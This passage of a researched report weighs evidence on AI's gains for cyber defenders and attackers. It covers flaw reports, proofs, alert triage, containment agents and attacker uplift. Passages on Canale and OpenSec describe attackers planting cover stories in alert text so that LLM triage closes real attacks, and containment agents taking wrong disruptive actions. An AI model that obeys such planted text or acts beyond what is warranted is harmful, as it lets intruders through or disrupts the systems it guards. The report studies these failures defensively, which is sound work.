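An AI that wrote perfect fixes instantly would reduce the exposure by at most a third. Halving the installation time would reduce it by the same amount. The 40-day figure is invented, but it is close to the 43-day average in Verizon's 2026 breach report.

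Some days of exposure may be more dangerous than others. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw, and InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument that AI agents are shortening the time this takes. If so, the 40 days after the fix carry more of the risk than the 20 days before it, and shortening exposure by 30 percent reduces the risk by less than 30 percent.

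The 40 days also include any delay in releasing the fix. Open-source developers usually write a fix in the main copy of the code and then have to add it to each older version that people still use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses what Nisimi calls "backport gaps", where the main copy has a security fix but a released version doesn't. Bressers says these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. That could help defenders release missing fixes, but even a company that installs every update promptly remains exposed until the developers release the fix.

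An analyst can avoid confusing these steps by recording four dates for each flaw: when someone reported it, when a correct fix existed, when a version containing the fix came out, and when a given share of users had installed that version. Anthropic's public counts cover the first two reasonably well. They don't show when users installed the fixes, so they can't be used to estimate exposure.

### Do more findings overload the people who fix them?

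*The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes the work that each report creates, from the point of view of someone who packages software for Gentoo Linux. Maintainers have to decide how serious each report is, which depends on how people use the software. If the report comes with a fix, they have to check that it works and doesn't break anything else. Even if they think a flaw is trivial, it may already have a public entry with a high severity score, and then users' security scanners keep flagging it until somebody deals with it.

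For example, Cornelißen recounts that Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the well-tested project curl, spent hours in May checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview. Only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. According to VulnCheck, curl later decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen notes that these numbers come from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because it gets so many reports from all sources.

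AI also tends to exaggerate how serious flaws are. Cornelißen cites an analysis, quoted by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. When nine out of ten reports are rated that severely, the ratings do little to help maintainers decide which to read first.

The usual reply is that AI can also sort the reports and write the patches. Early in 2026, Anthropic said it was speeding up its work on automated patching. Three kinds of data bear on whether AI can do this work.

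**Sorting reports.** The AIxCC organizers sent the systems 13 alerts from a tool that looks for suspicious code without running it. Eight described real flaws and five were false. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 right. A system that called every alert real would have got 8 right, and 13 alerts are too few to show that the models were better than that.

**Writing patches.** The best contest systems got about four out of five patches right, which saves time for a maintainer who would otherwise write all of them. But wrong patches can also pass the tests, so somebody has to read every patch. AI therefore reduces the time spent writing patches more than the time spent checking them, and checking is already the bottleneck. Anthropic says it is limited by how many findings people can validate, and by October it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000.

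If AI were helping to repair flaws as fast as it helps find them, the number of reported but unpatched flaws should stay roughly level. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the count of reports in May, which can be compared with the count in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
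| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 3 flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. The share they had patched doubled, but the backlog almost tripled. Some of the 4,458 flaws need no patch because they are duplicates or Anthropic has withdrawn them, and others were only weeks old in November. The figures don't show how many patches AI wrote, but any help it gave with repairs wasn't enough to keep this backlog from growing.

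Smaller programs get a larger share of their findings patched. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws that Cornelißen's program reported in 15 projects. He attributes this to checking every finding and attaching reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it, which takes time and limits the number of reports. FuzzingBrain, another small program, has 36 patches for 62 findings. Both results are self-reported and involve few projects, but they are consistent with the earlier result that companies using an Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

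The overload objection therefore holds for open-source projects that receive many outside reports, but it is much weaker where the finder checks each report first or owns the code. In *OSS Scanner*, the terms of an opt-in service that launched in October, Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed. The service sends projects reports that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic says it is for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A map should record open-source projects that receive outside reports separately from companies that scan their own software, because an average would not accurately describe either group.

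### Proving that a flaw isn't there

Fuzzing can reveal a flaw, but it can't show that none remain, because no test can try every input. Formal verification can show that flaws are absent, within limits, by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. A computer checks each step of the proof. It used to take years of expert work, which made it impractical for most software.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The process started from fuzzing tests that already existed:

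1. Each test is a small program that passes arbitrary input to part of a library.
2. The researchers turned the test into a precise claim: for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the claim.
4. Rocq, a proof checker, verified the proof.

Claude produced proofs that code would not crash for 239 fuzz-test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. A false claim has no proof, so trying to prove that code won't crash can expose a bug. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, including one for a memory flaw in libexpat,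 a widely used XML parser.

This is a large advance in what defenders can attempt, but each guarantee is narrow. It covers only the parts of a library that the test uses, so a company whose software calls other parts gets no assurance about them. It also applies only to code compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 processors are much more common in real use and harder to model. Leip's team combined AI models with expert guidance to produce what it believes is the first published proof of this kind for a whole x86 Linux program.

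A program proven never to crash can still be insecure. For example, it could accept the wrong password or show one customer another's records. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof establishes only what its specification states about its model of the program. They add that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove.

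The proofs and the fixes are separate gains under the CSF. A proof about code that was already sound doesn't change the code, but it helps with Identify because defenders learn from it where they don't need to look. The fixes improve the software itself, so they belong under Protect. Once users install it, a fix to the source code can help them whatever processor they have.

### Inventories, settings and access rights

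None of this would have protected the clerk's company, because the intruder had a working password. Tighter access rights might have kept the clerk's account out of the customer records. Dividing up a network can also help against AI attackers. ASD describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an AI attacker often failed to get further when the testers did this.

There is little evidence on whether AI helps defenders put such barriers in place. The results from AIxCC, the disclosure programs and the proofs concern work on code. The maps by Healey, NIST and the Australian Cyber Security Centre only suggest uses for AI in keeping inventories and managing settings. Each of these outcomes should therefore be recorded as "not assessed" rather than zero. Copying the score for flaw-finding would assume that skill with code carries over to these tasks.

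Useful trials wouldn't be hard to design. For inventories (ID.AM-01), a company could connect 20 unlisted devices to its network and compare how many an AI system and its existing scanner each find. For settings (PR.PS-01), it could use AI on a random half of its servers. After a month, it could count the departures from approved settings in each half, along with any outages the changes caused.

As with software flaws, finding unneeded access rights (PR.AA-05) doesn't remove them. Suppose an AI system lists 1,000 permissions that employees at the clerk's company don't seem to need. Administrators approve the removal of 600 but later restore 50 that employees need for their jobs, so the company has removed only 550. If nobody approved removing the clerk's access to the file server, the list had no effect on the theft.

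### Records for Identify and Protect

The Identify record uses the AIxCC final because it allows a comparison with a non-AI method on the same code. The Protect record uses Anthropic's open-source reports because they concern real flaws in software that people use. Both records get a C for evidence because the AIxCC final was a laboratory test and Anthropic's reports have no comparison.

| Field | Identify | Protect |
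|---|---|---|
| CSF outcome | Identifying and validating vulnerabilities (ID.RA-01) | Secure software development (PR.PS-06) |
| D3FEND technique | Asset Vulnerability Enumeration (D3-AVE), a loose fit | Source Code Hardening (D3-SCH) |
| AI system | Seven AIxCC finalists, August 2025 | Anthropic's open-source scan, to 2 November 2026 |
| Outcome | Planted flaws found in C and Java projects | Reported flaws patched in the projects' code |
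| Baseline | Ordinary fuzzing: 34 of 63 | Same projects without the reports: no figure |
| Effect, with range | 22 more flaws for all systems together; 7 to 16 each for six of them | 629 of 5,087 patched; net effect unknown |
| Grade of evidence | C | C |
| Share of defenders using it | Not measured | 680 projects received reports; share of users with the patches unknown |
| Harm from errors | False or exaggerated reports that people have to check | Maintainers' time; patches that pass tests but are wrong |
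| Who measured it | Zhang and colleagues, including members of finalist teams | Anthropic, which makes the AI |
| Not covered | Old code outside the contest, inventories | Installation (PR.PS-02), settings, access rights |

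## Evidence for gains in Detect, Respond and Recover

AI can improve detection by saving analysts' time or by catching more intrusions. Researchers have measured time savings with working analysts, but they have measured gains in catching intrusions mostly in simulations and on recorded attacks. Tests of AI that contains intruders also use simulations. Published guidance on recovery suggests uses for AI but gives no measured effects.

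### How false alarms fill the queue

Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day. Ten are malicious, and its detection tools flag nine of them. They also flag 0.1 percent of the harmless events, so analysts get about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If AI cuts the false alarms to 0.01 percent of events, about 8 percent of alerts are real. At ten minutes an alert, analysts then need 18 hours to review a day's alerts instead of 168.

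| | Before AI | Fewer false alarms | Fewer false alarms, but AI also closes some real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 to 6 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 8.3% | 4.8% to 5.8% |
| Hours needed to read every alert | 168 | 18 | 18 |

The middle column assumes that AI removes only false alarms. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested that assumption by simulating the logs of a large cloud company, with 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. A language model, Gemini 4, read each alert and could close the ones it judged harmless. It removed about 90 percent of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the tools had detected (31 percent). A smaller, cheaper model did the same for 17 (44 percent). The last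 column applies these losses to the example, treating each malicious event as a separate attack. Analysts save the same 150 hours as in the middle column, so measuring only their time would show no difference between the two cases.

Canale's final design avoids most of the losses. It links alerts about the same person, device or service before the model sees them, so an attack usually triggers several alerts and can still reach analysts if the model closes one. The riskiest alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if it reports at least 90 percent confidence. Over three simulated periods, the detection tools found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, it hid four attacks.

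In the first three periods, the language model cut false alarms by 12 a day but did not change the share of attacks caught, which was 61 percent. That share is a best case, because the simulated company logs everything and Canale had tuned the detection rules on most of the attacks. The design found 88 percent of attacks of the types used for tuning and only 17 percent of the rest. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems detected the activity of authorized testers only once while staying within the limit on false alarms.

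Attackers also control some of the text the model reads in an alert, such as a file name or a stated reason for access. Canale had a simulated attacker rewrite this text and try again after each verdict. Direct orders to the model rarely worked, but cover stories did, such as a claim that engineers had approved an urgent repair. Among attacks that the smaller model would have left open without the rewriting, the attacker got 56 percent closed within eight tries. Gemini 4 closed 17 percent on the first try and no more after that, and the final design missed none of the seven attacks tested. This is a hard test because a real intruder would rarely see the model's verdicts.

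### Trials with working analysts

Microsoft's 2024 studies of AI assistants reported faster and more accurate security work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) followed them with a randomized trial of a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had labeled malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but wasn't told about the agent.

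The agent made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the collection, so Bono introduced some by attaching false verdicts and plausible reasons to a few of the emails. Each queue had one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. In normal use, the product closes the emails it clears and analysts never see them. In the trial, analysts judged every email, which let Bono calculate what the results of normal use would be for agents of different accuracy.

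| Measure | Without AI | With an error-free agent | With an agent that is 80 percent accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails found per minute, compared with no AI | 1 | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| Share of malicious emails caught | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| Share of emails called malicious that were | 42% | 100% | 88% |

These figures apply when about 12 percent of reported emails are malicious, as in the real collection. If 20 percent are malicious and the agent is 80 percent accurate, the speedup falls to 3.1 times, because there are fewer harmless emails to skip.

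The results can't support Bono's conclusion that the extra speed doesn't reduce protection. After adjusting for experience, Bono found that analysts with the 80 percent accurate agent caught 4 percentage points fewer malicious emails than those without AI. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the reported p-value implies a 95 percent range from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better. That is wider than the 3 points either way that Bono gives as an example of an acceptable change.

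About four-fifths of the gain in speed comes from skipping the emails the agent clears, so the agent's misses matter a lot. Having people check those emails helps less than one might expect, because analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46 percent of the malicious ones, while analysts without AI missed 17 percent of the same emails. Bono takes this as a reason to let the agent close the cleared emails by itself. A company could also give analysts a random sample of them without the verdicts to estimate how many attacks the agent misses.

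*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied real alerts without a control group. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations center for 14 months and built an agent that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. During the final four months, six other analysts used it on 108 tickets.

The three main users took a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes per ticket with the agent. By their own estimates, the same work by hand took the first user 10 to 20 minutes, the second about 15, and the third between 8 and 30 depending on the ticket. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30 to 50 percent. The real saving could be larger, because the recorded times include interruptions, or smaller, because the analysts estimated their own manual speed and chose which tickets to give the agent.

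Analysts used at least part of the agent's draft in 91 percent of their reports but agreed with its verdict on only 67 percent of tickets. Of the 40 alerts the agent called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those were the same alert, about a kind of connection that students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew how common these connections were, but the agent had no tool that could provide that information.

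Hardly anyone used the agent until the researchers added screenshots of each source, which analysts could check at a glance and paste into their reports. Its share of tickets rose from about 1 percent in the first four weeks to 48 percent in the last four. None of these figures measures whether the center caught more intrusions.

### Benchmarks of alert analysis and investigation

Benchmarks test models without analysts and differ in how much of the work they leave to the model. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) asks multiple-choice questions about malware reports and threat intelligence. An answer is fully right only if the model picks all the correct options and no others, according to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025). *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticizes this format because the model doesn't have to find the evidence in raw logs. A high score would show that a model understands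 a prepared report.

In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), models have to search for answers by querying 57 tables of logs from a fictional company with eight staged attacks. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn 0.4 for finding the last step before it, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest average in the 2026 version of the paper, 0.606, compared with 0.293 for the older GPT-4o. Because of the partial credit, 0.606 is not the share of questions it answered correctly. Much stronger models have come out since. The questions start from an alert in a known attack, so in CSF terms the benchmark is closer to investigating an incident (Respond) than to noticing one (Detect).

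Two benchmarks test whether a model can tell real alerts from false ones. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98 percent of the alerts in one small set, where each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave a model only an alert and let it search the company's logs. They tried five common ways of organizing an agent's work on 1,247 alerts, mostly with the older GPT-4.1, and all five missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts.

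The agents tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless, although it could equally mean that they had searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one of the five designs, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on to an analyst. Using the same model, it missed only 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts.

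The improvement is large, but the sample is unusually easy to sort. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught two more attack alerts than the new system did, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known that in advance, but it means the test provides little evidence about subtler attacks, such as an intruder using the accounts clerk's password. All 220 alerts came from somebody scanning a website for weaknesses.

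Threat hunting is harder still because the model gets no alert. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models between 75,000 and 135,000 log records and asked them to mark the malicious events. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, marking an average of 3.8 percent of the malicious events. A model that misses most of these events may still catch the intrusion, because one event can be enough to start an investigation. The models date from April 2026 or earlier.

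| Study | Analysts' time | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bono | 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | 88% with an error-free agent, compared with 79% without AI; no significant change with an 80 percent accurate agent |
| Banstola and colleagues | An estimated 30 to 50 percent less per ticket | Not measured |
| *CyberSOCEval* | Not measured | Not measured |
| Wu and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured; the questions concern known attacks |
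| Tsegai and colleagues | 18.4% of alerts left for analysts to read | 96.9% of attack alerts in one recorded attack |
| Chona and colleagues | Not measured | 3.8% of malicious events |
| Canale | 12 fewer false alarms a day | 61% of simulated attacks, with or without the language model |

None of these studies counts the intrusions into real organizations that defenders caught with AI and would have missed without it. There are also no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defense, according to *AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates questions for Congress. The assessment, based on literature, interviews and a meeting of experts, describes defenders using AI to analyze network traffic, scan for newly known vulnerabilities and search source code for flaws. Its policy options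 include building more environments for testing AI and checking whether a tool is worth its cost.

### Containing an intruder, and containing the wrong thing

Once an AI system can act on an alert, a false alarm can do more harm than waste ten minutes of reading. In the base-rate example, even the better queue has 100 false alarms and nine real alerts a day. A system that locked an account after every alert would lock out about 11 innocent users for each intruder. If each wrong lock costs $100 in lost work, each correct one has to prevent about $1,100 of damage to break even. If the system cuts off a server instead and each mistake costs $20,000, the break-even point is about $220,000. Both thresholds are ten times higher with 1,000 false alarms a day, so reducing false alarms makes more kinds of response worth automating.

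*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how often models act against the wrong target when trying to contain an attack. In the simulated attack, which closely resembles the clerk's case, an attacker phishes an employee, uses the stolen credentials, spreads to another machine and tries to steal data. The model can search logs and read emails, some of which contain text planted to mislead it. It can also isolate machines, block internet domains and reset user accounts. Four models each faced 40 such attacks.

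| Model | Attacks in which it took any action | Attacks in which it took a wrong action | Wrong-action attacks as a share of those in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

When the models acted, they always identified the real threat, but they usually acted against something harmless as well. Barnes calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it waited longer and made fewer mistakes. The last column suggests that its error rate was lower largely because it acted less often. When it did act, it was about as likely as most of the others to do something wrong, and in 15 of the 40 attacks it did nothing to stop the intruder.

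The tested models date from late 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. People lock the wrong accounts too, and without a human baseline, the error rates can't show whether a company would be better off with the AI. The test covers only containment, not removing an intruder completely (RS.MI-02), which also requires finding every backdoor and stolen credential.

### Chismon's argument that attackers can use AI more freely

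In September 2026, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that defenders can't put AI agents to work the way attackers can. As Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports it, the argument has four steps:

1. Attackers get a clear sign of success, such as malware that contacts its controller, and automated tools work well with clear signs.
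2. Defensive work doesn't always have a clear sign of success.
3. An attack that goes wrong may simply fail, but a defensive action that goes wrong can take down the systems it was supposed to protect.
4. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result, with automated defenses struggling to keep up.

The first two steps describe detection well. A quiet day can mean that there was no intruder or that nobody noticed one, and the agents that closed alerts after an empty search wrongly assumed there was none. Work on software flaws fits less well, since a defender can test whether a known attack still crashes the program after a fix. Attackers can also see false signs of success, as when an intruder copies records from a decoy server and believes the theft is working.

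The results from *OpenSec* support the third step, at least for the models Barnes tested. How much that step separates attackers from defenders depends on the attacker. A criminal who tries thousands of companies loses almost nothing when an AI agent makes a mistake at one of them, but a spy who has spent months getting into a particular ministry could lose all of that work through one clumsy command.

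The fourth step is too broad if "each defensive action" includes looking things up and sorting alerts, since defenders already let AI do both without approval. Microsoft's agent closes emails by itself. The university's agent runs its searches unsupervised because its tools can only read data, so a mistake wastes an investigation without damaging any system. The argument holds best for actions that change a live system, such as locking accounts or changing firewall rules.

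Even there, it doesn't establish how much attackers gain overall. Martin notes that software makers had released patches at record rates since June, but attacks had not risen comparably by September. Attackers may be slower to use their freedom than the argument assumes, or the extra attacks may not have shown up yet.

### Starting with actions that are easy to undo

Chismon also says that organizations can begin with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat intelligence for analysts. The NCSC suggests judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. International guidance that the NCSC co-wrote also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks at first, according to an NCSC post republished by New Business. In the clerk's case, a company might compare four actions.

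| Action | What a mistake costs | How to undo it | Effect on the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather logs and draft a report | A wasted investigation | Nothing to undo | None until somebody acts |
| End the clerk's session | A minute to log in again | Log in again | Small, because the password still works |
| Lock the clerk's account | Perhaps an hour of the clerk's work | Unlock it | Stops new logins with that account |
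| Cut off the file server | Everyone who needs the server stops working | Reconnect it, although the lost hours are gone | Stops the copying |

The safest actions in the table do the least to stop the theft. Locking an ordinary employee's account is a good candidate for automation because it is useful and easy to undo. The company could let AI lock such accounts immediately but require human approval for actions on the file server, accepting that an intruder may keep copying files while the system waits for approval. It should also limit how many accounts the AI can lock in an hour. Barnes expects attackers to plant text that tricks agents into containing the wrong things, and an attacker who can trigger locks at will could shut out the whole accounting department.

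Closing an alert is riskier than it looks because, although anyone can in principle reopen it, nobody has a reason to look at it again. A clerk who is wrongly locked out will call the help desk within minutes, but a wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed until customer records are found for sale. A company that considers only whether an action can be reversed when deciding what to automate could therefore automate mistakes that it never discovers.

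Human approval also seems to be a good check on unnecessary actions but a poor one on missed attacks. At the university, the agent labelled the alert malicious or uncertain in 70 drafts, and analysts struck out the recommended action in 34 of them, twice because somebody had already taken it. In Bono's trial, analysts with AI were no more likely than those without it to misjudge a harmless email that the AI had wrongly flagged, but they were much more likely to miss a malicious one that it had wrongly cleared.

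GAO's 16 policy options include having humans authorize consequential actions initiated by AI, keeping a predictable fallback (such as fixed rules or manual procedures) for critical security work, and restricting autonomous AI in consequential roles until somebody has certified it. GAO offers these for policymakers to consider and doesn't recommend any particular one.

The NCSC hopes to go further with its planned Cyber Shield, a system of agents that would find weaknesses and defend against them, possibly without human intervention, according to Computer Weekly. The plan calls for AI reliable and explainable enough to use in working systems at scale, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Chismon acknowledges that making autonomous defense safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem.

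### Recovery

The main outcomes to measure for Recover are the time needed to restore systems and the amount of data lost. Healey imagined automatic rebuilding with little downtime. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest eight uses of AI in recovery, and the National Academies describe a future of continuous, AI-enabled defense that includes incident response. All three are proposals, and none includes a measurement of either outcome.

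The closest figure for Recover comes from the World Economic Forum's *Empowering Defenders* (2026). Organizations that used AI extensively in security had breaches that were about 80 days shorter and cost $1.9 million less on average. The 80 days can't all be credited to Recover, because a breach can also be shorter when somebody discovers or contains it sooner, even if restoration takes just as long. The figure is also a correlation. The World Economic Forum says larger companies with more money and technical experience are more likely to use AI, and those advantages could themselves affect a breach.

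Gains from alert analysis don't carry over to recovery, because different things limit how fast each can be done. Suppose a company needs two hours to plan a restoration and ten hours to copy a database from backup. If AI cuts the planning to ten minutes, the total falls by about 15 percent, from 12 hours to just over 10. If the last backup was at midnight and an attacker destroyed the data at three in the afternoon, the company also loses 15 hours of work, however fast it restores the rest.

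AI could reduce data loss if it helped a company find the newest backup from before the intruder arrived. A team that can't tell when the intrusion began may have to restore a week-old backup to be safe. To test this in a recovery drill, the organizer could give matched copies of a damaged system to teams with and without AI, then record how many hours each system took to pass its checks and how many hours of data were lost. The organizer should also count the intruder's tools left on the restored machines, because restoring a system faster isn't a gain if the intruder can use those tools to get back in.

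### Records for Detect, Respond and Recover

Detect has separate records for analysts' time and the number of attacks they catch, because the effect on one doesn't determine the effect on the other. Both use Bono's trial, which has the best comparison. The trial gets a C despite being randomized, because analysts judged prepared emails on a survey platform instead of doing their normal work. The Respond record has an error rate but no estimate of a gain. The Recover record is marked "not assessed".

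| Field | Detect: analysts' time | Detect: attacks caught | Respond | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSF outcome | Analyzing potentially adverse events (DE.AE-02) | Analyzing potentially adverse events (DE.AE-02) | Containing incidents (RS.MI-01) | Confirming normal operation (RC.RP-05) |
| D3FEND technique | Message Analysis (D3-MA) | Message Analysis (D3-MA) | Network Isolation (D3-NI), DNS Denylisting | Not assessed |
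| AI system | Microsoft's phishing agent, 2025 | Microsoft's phishing agent, 2025 | Four models from late 2025 | None |
| Outcome | Malicious emails found per analyst minute | Share of malicious emails caught | Intrusions contained without disrupting anything else | Hours to restore systems; hours of data lost |
| Baseline | Analysts without the agent | Analysts without the agent: 79% | No human baseline | Not assessed |
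| Effect, with range | 3.1 to 6.5 times as many, depending on accuracy and the share of malicious emails | 13 points more if the agent makes no errors; 4 points fewer if it is 80 percent accurate (range: 15 fewer to 8 more) | Unknown | Not assessed |
| Grade of evidence | C | C | C | None |
| Share of defenders using it | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not assessed |
| Harm from errors | Counted under attacks caught | Harmless emails wrongly called malicious | Wrong actions in 45 to 82.5 percent of simulated attacks | Not assessed |
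| Who measured it | Bono, at Microsoft, which makes the agent | Bono, at Microsoft, which makes the agent | Barnes, at Arc Intelligence | Nobody |
| Not covered | Other kinds of alert | Intrusions that don't begin with a reported email | Removing intruders (RS.MI-02), real systems | Everything until somebody runs a trial |

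## Estimates of attacker uplift by stage and their units

Estimates of AI's help to attackers are easier to arrange by attack stage than the defensive records because most start from ATT&CK or the kill chain, but they measure different things. Some give the share of attackers who use AI at a stage, and others give the stage's cost or the attacker's chance of getting through it. The newest government tests record whether a model can carry out a simulated intrusion by itself.

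### How often attackers use AI for a technique

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations across all 14 of that version's tactics.

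Their unit is the share of accounts that used Claude for a given technique or tactic. The share is 84 percent for Defense Evasion, which covers hiding from security tools or disabling them, and 67 percent for developing malware. It is 6.5 percent for Lateral Movement, the kind of spread that the accounts clerk's intruder used to reach the file server.

These shares don't measure how much AI helps. Suppose AI saves an attacker ten minutes on disguising a malicious file and forty hours on spreading through a network. If 650 out of 1,000 attackers use it for the first task and 65 for the second, it saves them a total of about 108 hours on the first and 2,600 hours on the second, or 24 times as much.

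Tests of a model's ability can rank the stages in the opposite order from Anthropic's data. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evasion. The two results don't conflict, because Anthropic's data concern other models and real attackers. Attackers may ask for help with evasion so often because nearly all of them need it, whether or not the help is good.

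Guru and colleagues give each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Accounts that used Claude for Lateral Movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The score doesn't measure uplift. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker's profile, including intent and technical skill, another 35 on how far the model and its interface could enable the harm, and 30 on the actual or potential impact. A skilled attacker can therefore score higher than a beginner who gains more from AI.

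One espionage group got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. It stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out one stage after another with little human direction. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that a table of technique frequencies can't capture this kind of uplift. Any stage-by-stage map also misses it, because the uplift comes from linking the stages together.

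The sample is also selective because it includes only accounts that Anthropic noticed and that had enough detail to map. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, attackers combine hacking software with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. Anthropic can't see what people do with another developer's open model on their own computers.

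Detection rates may also vary by stage. Suppose 100 accounts use Claude to write malware and another 100 use it to move through networks. If Anthropic catches 80 of the first group but only 10 of the second, because their commands look like ordinary system administration, its data will include eight times as many accounts writing malware as moving through networks, although the two uses are equally common. Guru and colleagues say improved detection may also have contributed to the rise in the share of accounts with at least medium risk, from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second.

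ATT&CK has since split Defense Evasion, the largest tactic in the data, into two tactics. The 84 percent can't simply be divided between them, because one account may have used Claude for both.

### What each stage costs the attacker

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AI matters most where it makes an expensive stage of an attack cheap. They compare their method to measuring inflation, in which statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods. The researchers' basket contains seven kinds of attack, which they chose after studying more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

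Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how many working days a Google expert of median skill would need to repeat 13 major attacks without AI, and what the direct expenses would be. The attacks included the WannaCry ransomware and the 2017 Equifax breach. To identify the expensive stages, the researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounted for at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost.

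| Kill chain phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, of 13 | Average share of cost | Fall in total cost if AI halves the phase's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | 18% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | 10% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | 9% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | 5% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | 4% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | 3% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | 2% |

The last column follows from the one before it. If these attackers cared only about cost, an AI that halved the cost of weaponization would help them more than one that made installation, command and control, and delivery all free.

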